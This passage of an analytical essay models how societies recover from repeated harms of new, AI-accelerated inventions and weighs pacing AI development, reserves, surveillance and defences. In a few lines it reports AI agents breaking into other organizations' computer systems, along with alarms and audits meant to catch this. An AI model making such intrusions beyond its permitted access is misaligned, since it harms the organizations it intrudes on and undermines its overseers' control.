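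The immune system shows that surviving one threat can protect against that threat while weakening defences against others. Someone who recovers from measles is usually immune to it for life, but a 2019 study of unvaccinated children found that measles had destroyed between 11 and 73 per cent of their antibodies against other diseases.

Knowing the remedy also does not always protect a society from the next shock. Officials in Tioga County, Pennsylvania, had been asking the state to dredge flood-prone streams since a hurricane's remnants flooded the area in 2024, according to a commentary on Resilience. In July 2026, floods hit the same communities again. *Daily night-time lights reveal prolonging global electric power system recovery times* (Mo, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports that power systems worldwide have been taking longer to recover from cyclones, despite decades of practice,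 though stronger storms or larger grids could be the reason.

### The long record of net benefit

Perhaps the broadest reason for optimism is Bostrom's view that the total effect of inventions so far has been overwhelmingly positive. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries, even though people also invented machine guns, leaded petrol and heroin in that time. Useful inventions helped pay for repairing the damage, and some, such as vaccines and sewers, protected people directly. If AI speeds up useful inventions as much as harmful ones, the overall effect could remain positive.

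But a society can benefit overall without hardening. A country can grow richer every year while its spare capacity shrinks, as banks did before 2008. The record also combines everyone's gains and losses, and some people had only losses. Bostrom says that no civilization seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions, but that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The thousandfold rise in population includes the descendants of the people who won these encounters but leaves out the societies that disappeared.

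The total also covers a period when harmful inventions mostly arrived slowly enough for people to adapt. The total would be much the same whether societies could have coped with ten times the pace or were already near their limit.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the accounts of gradual collapse by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm feeds the next. He says they leave out the feedback that would limit the harm, such as protest, strikes, new laws and political conflict. In these scenarios, he writes, society slides "towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition".

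Past resistance to new technology gives Jedlička some support. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union, with stronger protection for workers, might absorb job losses better than the United States, so he thinks a global, permanent decline is less likely than one that took different paths in different countries. He adds that people respond to AI as they understand it, so voters who blamed AI companies for layoffs might demand action even if the companies had little to do with the job losses.

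The criticism fits Kulveit and colleagues better than Kasirzadeh. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but assume that AI-run security forces could contain it. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes a failed attempt at reform, and her zigzag line allows for partial recovery. But neither explains why reform would keep failing in nearly every country for 15 years, which would have to happen for a collapse to be unrecoverable.

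The best reply is that reform can come too late. Parliament appointed the first factory inspectors in 1833, 22 years after Luddite machine-breaking began. Reform that slow would arrive long after a five-year burst of harmful inventions had ended. Jedlička himself says that the mechanisms he describes may take years or decades, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may delay change for decades more.

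Conflict also uses up the capacity a society needs to repair damage. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, a force as large as many of its armies abroad. Mass protest against AI might produce good laws, but for a while it could keep police, courts and ministers too busy to deal with fraud or new drugs. Whether protest strengthens a society depends on how quickly the conflict ends and who wins, which Jedlička regards as open. His criticism is a good reason not to treat collapse as the default, but it doesn't show that opposition would stabilize society.

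### When lessons outrun the damage

A small extension of the earlier model shows when repeated shocks do more good than harm. Suppose shocks of the same size arrive every $t$ years and people repair damage at rate $r$. Suppose also that the lessons from the first shock prevent a share $p$ of the damage from each later one. Society then never falls as low as it did after the first shock if

$$p>e^{-rt}.$$

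The right side is the share of the damage still unrepaired when the next shock arrives. If the lessons prevent a larger share than that, the society is hardening. If they prevent less, its low points get lower, though not necessarily dangerously low.

| Time between shocks | Share lessons must prevent, if the recovery rate is 0.5 a year | Share lessons must prevent, if the recovery rate is 1.5 a year |
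|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | Under 1% |
| 2 years | 37% | 5% |
| 1 year | 61% | 22% |
| 5 weeks | 95% | 87% |

Even a modest lesson is enough when shocks come five years apart, as in South Korea, but almost no lesson would be enough if they came five weeks apart. The 737 MAX crashes, five months apart, would have required a nearly perfect correction between them. Real recovery rates are hard to estimate. An EU risk index described by de Ruiter and colleagues counts people affected by a disaster at half weight after one year and quarter weight after two, which implies a recovery rate of about 0.7 a year. But Buijs and colleagues report that 33,000 victims of Haiti's 2010 earthquake were still living in camps more than a decade later.

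The share of damage that a society can prevent by learning from earlier shocks depends largely on how similar the shocks are. Lessons from one crash can help prevent another because aircraft of the same type share faults, and lessons from one earthquake can help with the next because both shake buildings in much the same way. But a building code does nothing about drought. In the Philippines, typhoon Haiyan destroyed coconut and banana trees in 2013, drought ruined crops in 2015 and 2016, and two more typhoons followed. Many farming households went further into debt each time.

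A shock's size relative to a society's reserves can matter more than its size alone. *Earthquakes, floods, and fiscal resilience* (2025) models a disaster in Croatia and Slovenia starting in 2026. The disaster worsens Croatia's budget balance by 4 per cent of GDP and Slovenia's by 2.5 per cent. But Croatia's public debt falls from 69 per cent of GDP in 2028 to 64 per cent in 2034, while Slovenia's rises from 78 to 83 per cent. Croatia's debt was already falling, which offset part of the damage, and the disaster harms growth more in Slovenia.

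National figures can hide which households suffer most. Sauer and colleagues found that poor Filipino households lost the most well-being, but that incomplete recovery mattered most for middle-income ones. These households could rebuild after one flood, but repeated floods prevented them from doing so. A state might be able to ignore the losses of its poorest citizens for a long time, however unjustly, but it can't easily ignore losses among the people who pay much of its taxes and staff its hospitals and police.

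Finally, some apparent hardening may come from looking only at survivors. Suppose half of all societies are tough and survive any given shock 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are fragile and survive it half the time. On average, 70 per cent survive their first shock. Among the societies left after three shocks, 85 per cent are tough, and 84 per cent survive the fourth. The survival rate rises even though no society has become tougher. Riris and colleagues write of the resilience of "survivor populations", and they included only regions with enough remains to study.

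### A burst of unlike inventions

A burst of moderately harmful inventions would do badly on most of these conditions. The inventions would arrive weeks or months apart, so people would still be repairing most of the damage from one when the next came. Some inventions would be alike, though. For example, OpenAI's alarms can catch each new break-in by its agents in much the same way, and new forms of online fraud probably share enough methods for banks to reuse much of what they learn.

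Drugs, drones and cyberattacks have little in common, so a police force that learned to stop drones near airports would be no better at identifying an unknown poison. Some lessons carry over, such as keeping cash in reserve, having backup systems and training people to investigate unfamiliar incidents. Governments usually learn these lessons from large shocks and stop applying them within a few years, as many did when they let their mask stocks run down before COVID-19.

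In the earlier example, ten incidents a year, each doing 4 units of damage, produced an average shortfall of 80 at a recovery rate of 0.5. Suppose that eight of the ten are alike and that learning from them halves their damage, but no lessons carry over to the other two. The average shortfall falls to 48, which is 40 per cent lower but still six times what it would be with one incident a year. If learning instead prevented 90 per cent of the damage from the eight, the shortfall would be about 22, and most of it would come from the other two.

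## Can defence and repair keep pace with harm?

In these estimates, people repair damage at the same speed however fast new inventions arrive. AI could speed up repair too, but how much depends on the kind of work involved. AI can do much of the reading, writing and calculating, but people still have to hold trials, rebuild houses and persuade frightened towns that their water is safe.

### What AI speeds up

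AI has probably helped defenders most with software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted in widely used programs and corrected 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. A month later, a researcher using AI tools sent the maintainers of curl a list of problems that led to about 50 corrections. But AI-written reports of imaginary flaws were also wasting the maintainers' time.

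A software fix only helps once people install it, and attackers can be ready to exploit a flaw within a week. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws it tracked in their internet-facing devices, taking a median of 32 days to do so.

Medicine has a similar gap between design and use. Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The American regulator authorized the vaccine 11 months later, and vaccinating half of humanity took about another year. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days, though a design that needed no freezer might have saved months. Early detection didn't help much either. BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports for signs of disease, warned its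 customers about the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but most Western governments imposed restrictions only in March.

Rebuilding and justice are even slower. After fires destroyed more than 10,000 homes around Los Angeles in January 2025, California offered software that uses AI to check building plans against the rules. A year later, owners had finished rebuilding only a handful of homes, because insurance disputes and construction costs delayed them as well as permits. In England and Wales, the Crown Court had a backlog of nearly 80,000 criminal cases by autumn 2025, about twice as many as before the pandemic. AI can transcribe hearings and summarize evidence, but a jury trial still needs a judge, lawyers and 12 jurors in a room for days.

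Legislation may be the slowest response. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

Replacing a vulnerable technology can take a long time even when defenders start early, as with encryption. Future quantum computers may be able to break the encryption that now protects payments and messages. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published standards in 2024, but technology companies have only recently started to deploy them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The move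 is slow partly because many applications and devices come with their own encryption, so organizations have to update each one separately.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by an internal AI model, on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that, at the sizes the standards use, the attack would take far more computing power than the best known methods, which are already impractical. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies then backed the US government's advice to adopt the new standards faster. If the attack had been practical, agencies would have needed replacement standards partway through a transition that will take nearly two decades, from the first search for new standards to the last deadline.

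Faster research does little to speed up control of a hazard if the later steps stay slow. Suppose control takes five years: one to identify the harm and design a remedy, and four to pass rules, train inspectors and install the remedy. If AI made the first step ten times as fast, control would still take 4.1 years. If hazards also arrived ten times as fast, there would be about 41 uncontrolled hazards at a time for every five now. A bank can keep up with fraud more easily if it can change its own filters overnight.

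### The case that societies will adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations can only change so fast, and that this would give institutions time to respond. They also point out that many defences don't depend on what AI can do. An email service, a web browser and a bank can each stop a scam, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience and oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, which would create single points of failure.

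*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls on what AI systems can do will weaken over time, because building a system of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Society will then have to reduce the harm by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. To reduce fraud that uses cloned voices, for example, a government could ban cloning a voice without consent, banks could call customers back before large transfers, and an insurer could repay the victims. Bernardi and colleagues don't expect adaptation to happen by itself, and they ask governments to build the capacity for it.

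However, slow adoption can delay defenders without delaying criminals, because defences also need adopters, while a gang can use a new technology on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for harms that need millions of users and for defences that a few large companies can install for everybody. It is weakest for small hospitals and town councils, which have to protect themselves against criminals anywhere in the world.

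Manheim's point that firms buy too little reliability also applies to defence. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes many kinds of safety as roughly public goods, which benefit people who don't pay for them.

### Which quantities to change

If AI doesn't speed up repair enough by default, governments and companies can change the other quantities in the model. In the earlier example, with ten incidents a year, 4 units of damage per incident and a recovery rate of 0.5, the options compare as follows.

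| Change | Average shortfall | Typical swing around it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 13 |
| Half as many incidents | 40 | 9 |
| Half the damage from each | 40 | 6 |
| Repair twice as fast | 40 | 9 |
| A quarter fewer incidents, a quarter less damage from each, and repair a third faster | 34 | 7 |

Halving the damage from each incident reduces year-to-year swings in total damage the most, which lowers the chance of a disastrous year. Three modest improvements together reduce harm more than halving any one quantity, because their effects multiply. Controlling hazards sooner mostly reduces the number of incidents, since an uncontrolled hazard keeps causing them.

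### Pacing AI to reduce arrivals

The main proposals of 2026 for slowing the arrival of new technologies concern AI itself. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

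In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each leading company give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

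President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He insisted that he was not playing down the risk (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a contest with China and that his allies called the warnings exaggerated or self-serving. Congress was divided over the idea.

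The White House reached a voluntary accord with six companies on how they check their own models. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027, partly to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. The accord might reveal break-ins by AI agents sooner, but it doesn't slow AI development.

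In November, Amodei (2026) then set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory testing, government power to block dangerous models, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, the heads of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The newspaper adds that Democratic victories in the November elections have made legislation more likely.

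These delays would be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain and thinks the last is slightly too low. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Over six more generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

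For gray balls, a short delay mostly postpones the rush of inventions without slowing it. If ten harmful inventions a year started arriving in June instead of January, the average shortfall would still climb towards 80. A slowdown would reduce the overlap only if it kept the rate lower for years, for instance by spreading a decade's worth of inventions over two decades. Lifland argues that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. The proposals are designed mainly to prevent a loss of control over AI, so any effect on new drugs or scams would be indirect, and criminals could keep using the models they already have.

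The months gained by a delay are still useful if people spend them on repair. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that delaying the next model helped Anthropic move staff to security work and find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This is the company's own count and doesn't show how many of the issues were serious, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence about what a pause can achieve.

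Slowing down would also cost money and might shrink the American lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese companies would have less new work to copy. An agreement between companies to slow down might also break competition law, so Amodei suggests limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

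### Would slowing invention delay the defences too?

Vaccines, fraud filters and tests for new drugs are inventions too, so a general slowdown would delay them. Whether the slowdown would still help depends on how much of the time needed to control a hazard goes into inventing the defence. Suppose ten hazards arrive each year and each takes five years to control, with half a year spent inventing a defence and four and a half years putting it into use. On average, 50 hazards are uncontrolled at any time. If all invention ran at half speed, five hazards would arrive each year, and each would take five and a half years to control because inventing the defence would take a full year. The average number of uncontrolled hazards would fall to 27.5.

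A slowdown of this kind would reduce the overlap between hazards unless invention accounted for the whole delay in closing them. But each hazard would stay open longer, so a hundred hazards would expose people to 550 hazard-years in total instead of 500. The slowdown is worthwhile if overlapping harms are much worse than the same harms spread out, but not if they simply add up.

The calculation also leaves out existing problems that new inventions would solve. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long slowdown would mean many more such deaths, which people would have to weigh against an uncertain reduction in the risk of collapse.

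A selective slowdown would partly avoid this drawback. Amodei's proposed waiting period exempts safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so companies could immediately use their newest models to make other models safer. The exemption would be hard to enforce because research that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more capable.

### Limiting the damage from each incident

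Some precautions limit the damage even from kinds of incident nobody has seen before. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. The delay gives them time to stop a scam without knowing how it works, but some honest customers' payments arrive late. Companies can also divide their networks into sections so that an intruder can't move freely between them. Gary Barlet, an executive at Illumio, a security company that sells software for this, told MeriTalk that it can determine "whether that's an incident or a catastrophe".

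In 2017, malicious software wiped the shipping company Maersk's computers around the world. Staff rebuilt the network in about ten days, partly because a vital directory of users and machines had survived on one computer in Ghana that happened to be offline after a power cut. Planned backups are much cheaper than a week without a network, but they cost money every year and show no benefit until something goes wrong.

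### Controlling hazards sooner

Besides regulating chemicals and drugs in groups, governments could develop defences before the hazards arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom says the order in which inventions arrive can matter even if people will certainly make them all eventually.

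COVID-19 vaccines provide some evidence that early research can speed up defence. Years before the pandemic, scientists studying MERS had worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, so Moderna could settle its vaccine design in two days. But governments and charities had to pay for that research before anyone knew when the next pandemic would come or which virus would cause it.

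This is a bigger problem with gray balls, since the inventions might have little in common, so general tools are a better investment. A laboratory that can identify unknown molecules is useful against any new drug or poison, and a service that sequences all the genetic material in a sample can detect a previously unknown virus. AI may be the most general of these tools. Amodei expects the same AI systems, if people use them for the right purposes, to be among the best defences against careless or malicious uses of AI, though his company sells such systems.

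Bostrom and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, both want defensive technology developed first, but Nielsen thinks they leave open how to make it profitable. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, including a possible "AI danger tax". Such a tax would make harmful products less attractive and could pay for defences. But officials would have to estimate harms before they happened, and the tax might discourage free AI models that benefit many people.

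### Reserves and surge staff

A little spare capacity can greatly shorten delays at an office that is nearly full. The office that took ten weeks per case at 95 per cent load would take about two weeks with a fifth more capacity. Staff would then be idle about a fifth of the time, which makes such reserves an easy target for government budget cuts. The extra capacity would be far too little if cases suddenly doubled.

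Reserves of money are easier to hold than reserves of trained people. Within weeks of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, Jamaica's catastrophe bond, a form of insurance that investors sell, paid the government its full $150 million. The storm had done about $8.8 billion of damage, so the bond covered less than 2 per cent, though Jamaica had other reserves and insurance. Investors can price hurricane risk because they have a long record of past storms. They would probably charge much more to insure a country against inventions that don't exist yet, or refuse.

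Governments could also move people from other work. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring during its delay, and plans to add over 100 more, according to Diario TI. A company can do this quickly because its engineers already have most of the skills, but retraining a tax inspector as a toxicologist would take much longer. AI might be a better reserve for routine work, since an agency could rent more of it within days and pay nothing while it was idle. The agency would have to decide in advance which cases the AI could handle and who would check its decisions.

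### Fewer links between failures

Manheim wants research funders to invest explicitly in technologies that promote resilience, and to consider how any new technology might fail and what would fail with it. Engineers usually back up a system with a nearly identical one, and the same flaw can disable both. In an ecosystem, several different species can do the same job, so a disease that kills one leaves the others. Using different systems as backups costs more, because somebody has to maintain each one, and programmers normally try to remove duplication for good reasons.

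Toyota's experience is some evidence that loosening such links helps. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped its supplies, it required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of computer chips. When chips ran short worldwide in early 2021, it kept its factories running longer than most rivals, although it had to cut production sharply that September. Finding the links is often the hardest part. Manheim cites research on firms in several industries in which 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers depended on the same supplier one step further back.

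Defences can create new links between systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, including those of airlines and hospitals that had bought its software for protection. Concentrating defence in a few companies speeds up control because a company can protect all its customers with one update, but a mistake in that update can reach all of them too. Organizations can reduce this danger by making parts easy to replace. For example, they can design systems so that staff can change the encryption algorithm without rebuilding everything around it, as the cryptographers' panel advised after Anthropic's discovery.

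### Policing, monitoring or resilience

Bostrom, Kasirzadeh and Manheim recommend different measures because they worry about different causes. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, making people's motives less varied, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. The policing would make it virtually impossible for any individual or small group to carry out acts that over 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. It would require real-time surveillance of nearly everybody, which he recognizes could be badly abused.

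Surveillance could make sense against a bomb that anyone could build, where one person who escaped attention might destroy a city. It does much less against accumulated harm, mainly because much of that harm isn't a crime. The makers of PFAS and leaded petrol were selling legal products that people wanted, and AI companies did not intend their agents to break into other organizations' computers. If a quarter of the damage in the earlier example came from crimes that surveillance could detect, and it stopped 90 per cent of them, the average shortfall would fall from 80 to 62, still far above the 8 of a calm world.

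Policing would help more if most of the moderately harmful technologies were new kinds of fraud and cyberattack, which is quite possible in the near future. But many people commit these crimes, and they often live in countries that won't arrest them. Watching everyone closely would also take investigators and money away from repair.

Manheim notes that neither policing nor making motives less varied would reduce fragility, because an overly complicated system can fail even if nobody wants it to. He accepts Bostrom's other two remedies, restricting technology and global governance. Global rules would help against some gray balls. For example, chemists who make new drugs can move to a country that hasn't banned those drugs, and only an agreement between countries can prevent this.

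Kasirzadeh recommends a network of oversight bodies that would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks that run through the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI. She argues that specialists in social harms and specialists in catastrophe work separately, so harms can build up in the gaps between their fields. Such a network suits gray balls better than policing does, because its members could notice that several agencies were short of staff at once even if no single hazard looked alarming.

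Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in July 2023, brings together fraud reports from banks, phone companies and police. Reported losses to scams fell by about a quarter in 2024, though some of the fall may have come from other measures or from victims reporting less. Sharing data costs little compared with the roughly A$2 billion that Australians still lost that year.

Monitoring leads to repair only if somebody acts on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings on file about how it was run, roughly three times as many as at similar banks. The US government then had to guarantee all the bank's deposits to stop the panic from spreading.
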